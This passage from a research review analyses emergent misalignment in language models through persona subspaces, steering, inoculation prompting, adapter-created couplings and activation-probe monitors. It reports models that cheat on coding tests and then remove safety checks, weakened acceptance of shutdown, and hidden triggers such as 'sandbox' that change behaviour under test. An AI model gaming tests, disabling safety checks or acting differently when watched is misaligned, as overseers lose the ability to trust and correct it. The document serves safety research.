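The margin makes it possible to examine the very first step of training. With $L$ as the training loss on a dataset, the first update follows the direction $u = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)$ almost exactly, and its effect on the margin is proportional to

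$$R = \nabla M \cdot u.$$

$R$ was higher for insecure code than for the same code with an educational framing in 69% of 75 question groups. This fits the inference account, since only the apparent intent differed. However, the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions shared, and ordinary harmless chat data pointed towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did.

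After full training, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, and models trained on the educational version, where the intent is benign, did so 4.5–8.0% of the time. Betley and colleagues found the opposite ordering in GPT-4o. The first-step result may be real, but we can infer little from it about how models behave after full training.

### Removing and adding the subspace

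The interventions are more convincing because they changed the model's written answers. For these, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on harmful data and used a version of the persona subspace with four dimensions at each of three layers. In one condition, Nadaf deleted this subspace from the activations throughout training.

The table gives the share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned, over 83 groups of questions.

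| Condition | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace deleted during training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace deleted during training | 27.5% |

Conversely, adding the persona directions to the model that had not been trained on harmful data raised misalignment from 0.0% to 45.4% as the strength increased, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Adding random vectors of the same length had no effect. Nadaf chose the subspace before training any model on harmful data, and these results are strong evidence that it can cause broad misalignment.

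The deletion may have prevented the narrow learning itself, not just its spread. Fine-tuning was supposed to teach the models to give reckless advice in one domain, and deleting the subspace reduced their success at this from 0.902 to 0.000. A developer wouldn't want the reckless advice anyway, but if the models never learned to give it, the experiment doesn't show that one can stop such learning from spreading. Part of the drop comes from the measurement, because Nadaf scored both the narrow task and its spread with the same rating of alignment. A harmless fine-tune still succeeded completely under the same deletion, but its success was also scored with that rating, so this doesn't show that the deletion left learning intact.

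The random control is also an easy test to pass, because a few random directions capture almost none of an activation's length. The persona subspace probably captures more, and Nadaf didn't test a random subspace that captures as much.

Nadaf also tested whether the result depended on a benign trait, the model's usual assistant manner. The persona directions overlapped substantially with the direction for this trait, with an average cosine of 0.565. When Nadaf removed the overlap and repeated the experiment, misalignment still fell to 0.0%, so the deletion's effect did not depend on the assistant manner.

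Deleting the subspace after training had a smaller effect, removing 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%), while deleting a random subspace removed none. The fine-tuned model's misalignment therefore seems to depend partly on something outside the subspace, unless deletion works less well after training.

Blocking the same directions in the weights had almost no effect on misalignment. When Nadaf stopped the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along the persona subspace, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Training could presumably still change other directions that later layers convert into the persona signal.

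### A distinct direction that Nadaf couldn't remove selectively

Portraying a villain in a story is a harmless ability, though a misaligned model might have it too. If a standing disposition to behave badly has its own direction, deleting that direction should reduce misalignment without making the model worse at portraying villains. Nadaf tested this in four steps.

1. Find a direction for the standing disposition. The model reads one response twice, after instructions that describe the assistant as misaligned and after instructions that describe it as aligned.
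2. Find a subspace for portraying bad characters. The assistant stays helpful throughout, but in one case its task is to quote a villain and in the other a neutral character.
3. Subtract from the first direction whatever lies in the second subspace. At the three layers tested, 98.6–99.4% of the direction remained.
4. Delete the remaining direction from what the model's weights write at those layers, then measure the margin for misaligned answers and a similar margin for portraying bad characters.

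The deletion lowered the misalignment margin by 0.23 and the portrayal margin by 0.46. If misalignment and the portrayal of bad characters were separable in practice, the misalignment margin would have fallen much more than the other. The difference between the two drops, which Nadaf calls selectivity, was −0.23 (95% interval −0.84 to 0.35). The deletion therefore showed no sign of reducing misalignment selectively, and if anything it impaired the portrayal of bad characters more.

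This appears to be functional entanglement with almost no geometric entanglement, although the 99% figure is weaker evidence of separation than it sounds. A direction whose cosine with another subspace is about 0.17 still keeps 98.6% of its length after losing everything it shares with that subspace. Earlier experiments on personality and empathy vectors showed that small overlaps can matter, and they may matter here too. Before the subtraction, deleting the disposition's direction lowered the misalignment margin by 0.42. About half of that effect seems to have disappeared with the last 1% or so of overlap, although this difference could be noise.

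The interval is also wide enough to include a moderate selective benefit. When Nadaf recalculated it with each question as one observation, the interval extended beyond the range set in advance for calling the two effects equal. The experiment therefore doesn't show that misalignment and portrayal are inseparable. It also used the original, well-behaved model, which had very little misalignment to remove.

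The reverse intervention, deleting the main direction for portraying bad characters, was more selective. It lowered the portrayal margin by 0.80 but the misalignment margin by only 0.05. Such an intervention may therefore damage the harmless ability with little effect on the dangerous disposition, which is the opposite of what a developer wants.

### Why editing the weights failed

Nadaf tried two other ways of editing weights after training. One was to take published models that had become misaligned and subtract the part of their weight change that lay in the persona subspace. This had no useful effect in any of the three models tested. Where anything clearly changed, the narrow behaviour fell more than the broad misalignment.

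The failure isn't surprising, because the persona part was only about 0.3% of the squared size of the weight change. A random subspace of the same size (up to 12 of 5,120 dimensions) would contain about 0.2%. Fine-tuning had hardly changed the weights along these directions, even though Nadaf could control misalignment by deleting or adding the same directions in the activations.

The other experiment tested whether an edit had removed the disposition or only hidden it. Nadaf deleted the persona subspace from the output of six weight matrices in the original model, then added persona vectors to the activations at increasing strengths. If the edit had removed the disposition, misalignment should have returned only at a higher strength. The margin instead began to rise at the same strength as in the unedited model, then rose about 21% faster.

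Nadaf then extracted the persona directions again from the edited model. About 97% of what this recovered lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. The figure describes the model's activations, so it doesn't mean that the deleted weights had been restored. The edit changed only six of the 96 matrices that write to the residual stream, and the other 90 could still write into that subspace.

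This also limits what we can conclude from the test of strength. Nadaf added the vectors directly to the residual stream. The edit had changed how the model writes persona information but left the layers that read it mostly untouched, so we would expect those layers to respond much as before. The result is good evidence that this kind of edit is inadequate, but weaker evidence that no edit could work.

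The paper is inconsistent about whether a trigger phrase in the prompt can bring the disposition back. The main text reports that the phrase raised the edited model's margin above the threshold for a return of misalignment, while an appendix reports that the margin rose but stayed below that threshold.

Restricting which weight changes training could make was more effective than editing the weights afterwards, but it had significant drawbacks. Nadaf used the weight changes of the three misaligned models to identify a "write core", an eight-dimensional set of directions shared by all three. Blocking changes along these directions during a new fine-tune lowered the misalignment margin by 0.54, compared with 0.15 for random directions. The rate of misaligned written answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

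The same restriction lowered the margin for portraying a capable bad character from 9.31 to 3.50, while the margin under the random restriction was 9.56. This is better evidence of functional entanglement than the separability test, because both effects were specific to the write core. But Nadaf tried only one strength, and a weaker restriction might have given a better trade-off. No intervention in the study greatly reduced misalignment while leaving the narrow trained behaviour intact.

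### A common direction or several

If one persona drives emergent misalignment, different harmful datasets should change a model in similar ways. Nadaf found that they did for medical advice, financial advice and extreme sports. Apart from the change common to all fine-tuning, the three models' activations shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. Training on bad financial advice also raised the misalignment margin on medical questions, and training on bad medical advice raised it on financial questions.

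The similarity extends to the attention heads that contribute most to misalignment. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same three subjects and found that three heads were among the top five contributors for every subject. Replacing the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original model reduced misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% for medicine, from 50.7% to 12.5% for finance and from 41.7% to 11.1% for sports. Replacing random heads in the same layers reduced it less.

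However, these datasets all contain reckless advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) added other kinds of data. For each fine-tuned model, they took the difference in mean activations between misaligned and aligned answers. They then compared these directions across datasets and found much less agreement.

| Base model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine |
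|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd tastes written as code | −0.12 |

The format of the data seems to matter as much as its content. Rewriting data from advice or chat into code, or from code into advice, changed both the direction and the amount of misalignment. Datasets in code format were on average about half as effective at causing misalignment as those in advice or chat format.

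Deleting a direction derived from a different dataset could even increase misalignment. In the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, 4.5% of answers were misaligned. Deleting its own direction reduced the rate to 1.3%, but deleting the direction derived from insecure code raised it to 15.3%. The two directions were almost orthogonal, so this looks like another strong side effect without geometric overlap. However, the reported comparison doesn't include deleting a random direction, so some of the increase may come from disturbing the model in general.

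*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied a related effect and also found different directions for different domains. It concluded that the datasets had not taught the model a single "evilness" vector. However, the training data were aligned, so the result may not carry over to training on harmful advice.

Li, Dai and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They found that a fine-tuned model misbehaves most on questions whose activations in the original model resemble those of the training questions. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a question's distance from the training data and the harmfulness of the model's answer averaged −0.73. Telling a model to be evil produced no such pattern on average, which they take as evidence that fine-tuning does something other than switch on an evil character.

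That conclusion seems too strong. For models told to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08 but varied widely between models, from −0.66 to 0.69. Fine-tuning might also strengthen a persona that the model adopts more readily on some questions than on others. The results do rule out an explanation based on one persona that is equally active everywhere.

This is compatible with Nadaf's finding that code has much the same persona subspace as the other domains. Nadaf derived that subspace from the way a model that had not been fine-tuned represents descriptions of writers. A model can represent reckless programmers and reckless doctors in similar ways and still learn different things from insecure code and bad medical advice.

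The most relevant result for the link with benign traits comes from the aesthetic tastes dataset, which contains harmless but unpopular preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on it also causes misalignment, and the resulting direction was as close to the medical advice direction as the financial direction was. Training a model on a trait that looks benign can therefore also make it behave dangerously, perhaps because people who profess terrible taste online are often joking or trying to annoy others. Nobody has measured how many unrelated *benign* traits shift when a model learns a harmless one, and that baseline is needed to test the strong claim.

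### Personality geometry after misalignment

Harmful fine-tuning seems to move a model along existing trait directions, mostly without rearranging them in ways that could make traits more entangled. *Intrinsic Guardrails*, by Aneja, Mittal and colleagues, compared the directions for the Big Five, the Dark Triad and traits such as evil and sycophancy before and after harmful fine-tuning, and found that the relations between them stayed much the same. Vectors from the original model could also control misalignment in the fine-tuned one. The angles between trait directions in a clean model are therefore probably a fair guide to those in a misaligned one.

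Deleting the evil vector raised misalignment above 40%, and strengthening it brought misalignment below 3%. This is puzzling because subtracting the toxic persona feature from GPT-4o and deleting the persona subspace from Qwen both lowered misalignment. One possible explanation is that the model uses its representation of good and bad conduct to avoid bad answers. If so, deleting a direction because of its sinister label could remove a safeguard.

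### Does reckless advice weaken acceptance of oversight?

Most tests of emergent misalignment count malicious or illegal answers, and few measure whether a model still accepts correction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured this in Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning it on 6,000 medical questions, with the share of harmful answers varied from none to all. The model then answered questions about whether it would accept being stopped or modified, and whether it would take more resources or autonomy than a task needed.

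In a small preliminary run, fully harmful training lowered the share of aligned answers by about 18 points for self-interest and about 16 for oversight, though the oversight result was borderline. The average over all seven dispositions fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. The damage therefore seemed to fall mainly on certain dispositions.

Kaplan then wrote new questions for these two dispositions, and the effects shrank, as one would expect after picking the two largest changes out of seven. Self-interest was 12 points worse than in a model trained on correct advice. Acceptance of oversight fell only from 88.5% to 85.8%, a difference too small to be reliable.

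These results came from a model that reasoned before it answered. The same fine-tuned models changed far more with reasoning switched off. The first three rows of the table give the percentage-point change in aligned answers relative to training on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
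| Self-interest, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Oversight, reasoning off | −1.7 | −2.8 | −10.1 | −19.7 | −17.2 |
| Shift along the corrigibility direction, as a share of the full shift | 18% | 37% | 56% | 88% | 100% |

Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can weaken a model's stated acceptance of oversight, even though the data contain nothing about shutdown or correction. Acceptance of oversight changed less than self-interest at every share of harmful data. When half the data were harmful, self-interest had worsened by 15 points and acceptance of oversight had hardly changed, although Kaplan's test could easily have missed a change of a few points.

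Reasoning appears to restore much of the original behaviour. In a separate run with fully harmful training, as few as 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall in oversight acceptance from 23 to 8 points. Kaplan found little sign that the model reasoned its way to a misaligned position and then hid it. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without reasoning first.

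The internal corrigibility reading rose steadily as the share of harmful training data increased, but harmless training also shifts such readings. Training on correct advice moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful content then moved it, yet did not make the model behave worse. Drift monitors based on these readings therefore need a harmless fine-tune for comparison.

A model's answer about shutdown is still weak evidence of what it would do. Kaplan also counted conditional acceptance as misaligned, so some of the fall may come from hedged answers rather than refusals.

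Wang and colleagues came closer to testing behavior. They examined versions of GPT-4o and o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by changing the tests that checked their code. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, but they were more likely than honestly trained models to remove safety checks in scenarios where the checks got in the way of another goal, such as efficiency. A model can therefore become more likely to interfere with oversight without showing the open malice that usually identifies emergent misalignment.

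This may reflect a learned habit of taking shortcuts more than any tendency to evade control. But it has some connection to the toxic persona feature, which was more active in the version of GPT-4o that cheated than in its honest counterpart. Adding that feature to the original model made it remove safety checks more often, and adding a feature for descriptions of crimes had a larger effect.

Results on reckless advice also extend less readily to other kinds of tasks. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment spreads readily from one subject to another when the task stays the same, but drops sharply when the task changes, even between similar subjects. Giving bad medical advice and giving bad financial advice are the same kind of task. Disabling a monitor in the middle of a long piece of work is a very different one, so the effect there is probably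 weaker.

Better tests of shutdown exist, but researchers have not yet connected them to this work. *ShutdownMod* (2026) measures whether agents comply when a shutdown request interrupts a task. It leaves for future research running the test on deliberately misaligned models and checking whether agents try to prevent the request from being sent. Running the test on models trained on reckless advice, and on matched models trained on good advice, would show whether the drop in stated acceptance of oversight extends to behavior.

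## Keeping an unwanted trait out during training

Deleting a persona subspace during fine-tuning kept Nadaf's model from becoming misaligned, but it may also have kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour. Developers usually want a model to learn most of what their data teach. Two methods try to keep out only the unwanted trait by deliberately bringing it out during training, so that the model doesn't learn it.

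### Supplying the trait from outside

Preventative steering comes from Anthropic's work on persona vectors. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure:

1. Extract a persona vector $v$ for the unwanted trait.
2. During fine-tuning, steer the model by adding $\epsilon v$ at one or more layers, for every token.
3. Update the weights as usual, but leave $v$ fixed.
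4. Stop adding $v$ once training ends.

A model can predict sycophantic training answers better when its activations lie further along the sycophancy direction. Adding the vector produces that shift, so training doesn't have to change the weights to produce it.

A toy model makes this more precise. Let $v$ have length one, and suppose the model fits the data best when its reading along $v$ is $t$ above where it started. Training changes the weights until their own contribution, $w$, makes up whatever the vector doesn't supply:

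$$w + \epsilon = t, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = t - \epsilon.$$

When the developer removes the vector, only $w$ remains. With no steering, the model learns the whole trait, and with $\epsilon = t$, it learns none. A stronger vector pushes the trait below its original level. Real training won't compensate this exactly, but the toy model is a decent guide to several experiments.

In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment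 from training on insecure code, reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored) and odd aesthetic tastes, though the models still learned those narrow behaviours.

The instruction has to describe the trait. A similar prompt that mentioned writing code but not errors gave no protection. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts protected better if they brought out the behaviour more strongly before training.

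*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea mathematically. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model's probabilities, $C_0$ a neutral context and $C_s$ the same context with the inoculation prompt. The prompt makes answer $y$ more likely by

$$A(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)}.$$

If training in the neutral context is equivalent to giving the answer a reward $r(x,y)$, training with the prompt reduces that reward to $r(x,y) - \beta A(x,y)$, where $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The more the prompt already accounts for an answer, the less training on that answer has to change the weights. But the formula covers only what the model learns with the prompt present, not how much of that carries over to other prompts.

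### Do the two methods work the same way?

Adding a trait's vector during training and using inoculation prompts probably don't work in the same way. Grant and colleagues compared the two methods in Qwen2.5-7B, mostly on data with evil answers. They looked at the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations, which shows how the activations would have to change to fit the data better. Without either method, training favoured more activity along the evil direction. Adding the evil vector reversed this, so that training favoured less, while inoculation prompts only brought the gradient along that direction close to zero.

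The researchers then manipulated the gradient directly during one pass through the evil data, without using either method.

| Gradient along the evil direction | Evil score after training (0–100) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76 |
| Forced to reduce the trait | 9 |
| Forced to increase the trait | 94 |
| Removed | 78 |

Reversing the gradient protects the model, which supports the proposed mechanism for preventative steering. Removing the gradient doesn't help, so inoculation prompting must also do something else. The forced gradients eventually made the models incoherent, so this is a test of the mechanism, not a usable method.

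Two other results support this. Inoculation prompts made the evil answers easier to predict, as expected if the prompts "explain away" the trait. The evil vector made those answers harder to predict at the strengths that protected best, which is consistent with the vector overshooting $t$. Preventative steering also reduced the trait in models that had already learned it. Inoculation didn't, although it has in other researchers' experiments.

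Grant and colleagues measured how the inoculation prompts changed the activations at every layer, and used the average changes as steering vectors. The evil score was 0.7 after training with these vectors and 48.9 after training with the prompts, so the two methods don't differ only in strength at a single layer. No one has yet fully explained how inoculation prompting works.

The same work found an asymmetric link between evil and sycophancy. On evil data, the evil vector reduced the final evil score from 90.8 to 42.6, while the sycophancy vector reduced it only to 81.2. On sycophantic data, the evil vector left a sycophancy score of 57.8, not much higher than the 50.0 with the sycophancy vector. Keeping evil out can therefore also affect how sycophantic a model becomes, but the reverse effect is weak. The gradients predicted this pattern before training began, so they can be used to look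 for some side effects in advance with little compute.

### Data that don't contain the trait

A developer may not know whether a dataset teaches a bad trait, so it matters how preventative steering affects a model trained on harmless data. In the toy model, harmless data corresponds to $t = 0$, which gives $w = -\epsilon$, so the trait should fall below its starting level.

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on normal medical answers and on answers the model had written itself, which shouldn't shift its behaviour. Neither dataset induced evil, sycophancy or hallucination. With preventative steering, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, and evil stayed at zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed.

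Less sycophancy and hallucination seems beneficial, though MMLU accuracy was the only side effect measured. The same overshoot could do harm with a trait such as caution, which a model can have too little of.

Chen and Arditi also taught the model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93% but made the model hallucinate more. Preventative steering during training left hallucination at its original level and accuracy at 79%. Steering the finished model to the same level of hallucination cut accuracy to 37%. Learning new facts and hallucinating are therefore linked, but a developer can separate them fairly well during training.

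Preventative steering may even help with a harmless task. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy on a question-answering test rose from 42.5% at steering strength 1 to 48.9% at strength 5. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the steering vector may prevent overfitting.

### Why the sign matters

In the toy model, subtracting the vector for a bad trait during training makes the weights learn more of the trait. Subtracting $s$ means $\epsilon = -s$, so the weights learn $t + s$ instead of the $t$ they would have learned without steering. Subtracting the vector from a finished model, however, usually reduces the trait.

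Drake and Eberstadt observed this in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice while steering it away from a misaligned persona. In the first run, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They have since repeated the experiment with different random seeds and in a larger model. The table gives averages over three runs.

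| Model | No steering | Steering away from the persona | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5–19.4% (range) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The random vectors had the same length and didn't raise misalignment, so the increase isn't a general effect of disturbing the model. Drake and Eberstadt attribute it to training overcompensating for the subtraction, much as in the toy model.

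Deleting a direction at one layer keeps the activations' component along it at zero however the weights change, so training can't compensate at that layer. When Drake and Eberstadt deleted the persona direction while training a small set of added weights on insecure code, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction.

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the contrast mainly to the data. They suggest that the persona is only a shortcut for learning insecure code, so the model can learn the task without it, but that it is part of the solution the model learns from openly harmful advice. The difference between subtracting and deleting seems at least as important, because Nadaf prevented misalignment by deletion even when the training data was openly reckless advice.

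They also steered the 32-billion-parameter model *towards* the persona while training all its weights on insecure code. Misalignment was 0.5%, the same as without steering. They take this as evidence that pushing along the direction during training can't produce broad misalignment. But adding a vector during training and removing it afterwards is preventative steering, which should reduce misalignment if it has any effect, so the result is weak evidence about whether the direction is enough to cause misalignment.

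### The effect on refusal

Early tests of preventative steering mainly measured capabilities, so *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, a November 2026 audit, also measured refusal. The researchers fine-tuned three models on data that induced sycophancy or hallucination, while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3. They measured harmful compliance with HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

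On the usual checks, coherence was steady or slightly better, and MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength changed. Fine-tuning without steering raised trait expression to 89–100%. The table shows attack success on HarmBench with and without steering, and how much of the trait remained at the highest steering strength.

| Trait and model | Attack success, strength 0 → 3 | Trait expression at strength 3 |
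|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% → 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-7B | 20% → 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5-14B | 48% → 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination made all three models much safer on HarmBench, and changed refusal more than it changed hallucination. Part of this apparently strong functional entanglement probably comes from the data. The hallucination data seem to have damaged refusal badly, since attack success without steering was far higher after training on them than after training on the sycophancy data. The researchers acknowledge that the vector may mostly have prevented that damage.

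The audit also did not test a random vector. Random vectors lowered misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, so some of the safety gain could come from disturbing training in general. This probably doesn't explain all of the gain, because most of it appeared at strengths where the models still expressed over 96% of the trait.

Sycophancy in Llama is the exception the audit stresses, because steering raised attack success on HarmBench. The increase was only 3.7 points in a single run, and compliance on XSTest fell by about 2 points, so the increase could be noise. A result for Qwen2.5-14B is more worrying. Steering against sycophancy left its HarmBench score unchanged and improved its StrongREJECT score, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts rose from 42% to 59%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that steering had no effect on safety, improved it,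 or worsened it, depending on the test.

These results may understate the effect of stronger steering. The audit added the vector at one layer and only partly suppressed the traits, while Chen and Arditi steered at every layer and reduced them to normal levels or below.

### When inoculation ties a trait to a prompt

Inoculation prompting can hide a trait instead of keeping it out. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models that behaved well on standard questions could still become misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt. Even prompts with the opposite meaning could trigger the misalignment. Training the model on answers it had generated itself, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

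Even when training marks bad behaviour with an invented word, ordinary words can also trigger it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers used a special "quarantine" token as the marker. The model's misalignment score on unfamiliar questions was 0.17 by default, 0.37 with a quarantine cue, 0.27 with "sandbox" and 0.33 with "simulation". A safety test might well contain either of the last two words, so the method could make a model behave differently in tests than in use.

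*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring back the trait if it put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. Similarity in wording was a weaker predictor. The evidence is only correlational, but it suggests that developers can't find every trigger by searching for similar phrases.

Some of the protection may not depend on what the prompt asks for. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* describes cases where an irrelevant prompt partly suppressed a trait, apparently because the model learned to show the trait only when that prompt was present. A fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed the wanted trait too. Rephrasing the prompt thousands of ways restored the wanted trait, but in most cases it also restored the unwanted one. Grant and colleagues found that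 irrelevant prompts gave no protection in their setup, so the size of this effect depends on training details.

Suppressing a trait may also not produce the opposite behaviour. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* found that inoculated models rarely corrected users' false claims about the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

An inoculation prompt has to bring out a trait to protect against it, which is harder when the trait is dangerous. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tried to use such a prompt to keep hate speech out of a safety-trained model, but the model refused the prompt and the method failed. They therefore trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They kept this adapter attached and frozen while they trained a second one on the real data, then discarded the first.

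In three experiments, including the one on hate speech, prompts couldn't bring out the unwanted trait. The method worked in all three, and preventative steering worked in two. The basic version of the method left fewer and weaker hidden triggers than inoculation prompting, but it kept less of the wanted trait. Averaged over nine experiments, the adapters offered the best trade-offs, though the uncertainty was too wide to say by how much.

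### Creating and removing couplings

If training can keep traits apart, it can also join them. An independent researcher used a frozen adapter to give Qwen2.5-7B a love of owls that appears only when the model is misaligned. The steps were:

1. Train an adapter on bad financial advice, which makes the model broadly misaligned, and freeze it.
2. With the adapter attached, train the underlying model on answers from a version of itself that loves owls.
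3. With the adapter detached, train the same model on its normal answers. Alternate between steps 2 and 3.
4. Discard the adapter.

The resulting model behaved normally. But when the researcher trained a new adapter on the same financial data, the model named owls as its favourite animal 91.7% of the time. Adapters trained on two other kinds of harmful advice, which the original training had not included, produced rates of 64.2% and 74.2%. The preference for owls was therefore linked at least partly to misalignment in general.

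The researcher then tried to remove the coupling behind emergent misalignment. In each of five rounds, they trained a new adapter on bad medical advice. They then trained the underlying model, both with the adapter attached and with it detached, to answer unrelated questions as the original model would. The table shows the results of training new adapters on harmful advice before and after this treatment.

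| Harmful advice | Broad misalignment | Misalignment on the same subject |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26% → 11% | 56% → 46% |
| Financial | 50.9% → 26% | 90.3% → 91.9% |
| Sports | 21.5% → 8.9% | 89.5% → 90.8% |

For finance and sports, broad misalignment fell by about half or more while the narrow behaviour stayed the same, which none of Nadaf's interventions achieved. The experiment was a small proof of concept, and the researcher didn't test for side effects on other traits. But it is good evidence that the link between narrow and broad misalignment can be changed, and that training alone can entangle a harmless trait with a dangerous disposition. It doesn't show how often ordinary training does this by accident.

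### Using coupling to spread good behaviour

Coupling is useful when the traits are good. OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* by replacing 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, including honesty, corrigibility and caution about irreversible harm. A comparison model was trained on the usual data alone with the same amount of computation.

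The average score on held-out conversations of the same kind rose from 0.406 to 0.607. This shows that the model learned what it was taught, but it is little evidence of transfer. Better evidence comes from 53 tests built by other teams, on topics such as deception, scheming and health. The model improved on 44 of them, and its average score across all 53 rose by 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and scores on three tests got significantly worse.

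In a stricter experiment, the extra conversations were all about health. The model still beat the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Training on bad medical advice can have the opposite effect, causing misalignment in other subjects. Rewarding general helpfulness on the original multi-subject conversations produced no significant improvement, so the reward mattered more than the subject matter.

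The training raised refusals from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. Refusals don't explain the overall improvement, since the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered. But some of the coupling clearly extends to ordinary helpfulness.

When the researchers later fine-tuned the trained model on bad medical advice, its general alignment score fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning. Any large amount of reinforcement learning might have made the drop smaller, so it isn't clear that the good traits were responsible.

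Good dispositions don't all change together, however. Across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between alignment tests was only 0.107. Improvements in honesty or fairness are therefore weak evidence that a model will accept correction, and corrigibility remained a relative weakness of recent models.

### What to check after changing a trait

A developer who changes one trait should test the finished model, without the vector, prompt or adapter used in training, for at least the following:

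1. **The trait itself.** It may have fallen too far, especially if the data didn't contain it. If the aim was to replace a bad behaviour, the test should also look for the good one.
2. **What the data were meant to teach.** A method can look safe because it prevented learning in general. Training a copy with a random vector of the same length helps to detect this.
3. **Refusal, on several tests.** These should cover harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that the model should answer.
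4. **Behaviour under prompts that resemble the training data.** Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. When a prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the figure was 25%.
5. **Other dispositions, both dangerous and benign.** Acceptance of correction and shutdown needs its own test, preferably one where the model has to act. None of the preventative steering experiments described here included one.
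6. **Behaviour after further fine-tuning.** The owl experiment shows that a coupling can stay invisible until later training activates it. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the developer should fine-tune a copy on mildly harmful data and repeat the tests.

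## Monitoring when harmful and legitimate cases overlap

Testing a finished model covers only the prompts someone thought to include. A developer can also monitor the model's activations while people use it and raise an alarm when the activations look dangerous. If dangerous and legitimate cases overlap in the activations, the monitor will miss some dangerous cases, flag some legitimate ones, or both.

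### How a monitor turns activations into decisions

Most activation monitors are linear probes. They combine the activations from an input's tokens into a single score and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

To catch 95% of harmful inputs, a developer can set $\tau$ at the fifth percentile of the scores of known harmful inputs. To limit false alarms to 1% of harmless inputs, the developer can instead set it at the 99th percentile of the scores of known harmless inputs. The chosen rate holds only for inputs that resemble the calibration examples. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so a probe with an excellent AUROC can still make bad decisions if $\tau$ is poorly chosen.

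### Harmful and legitimate requests on the same topic

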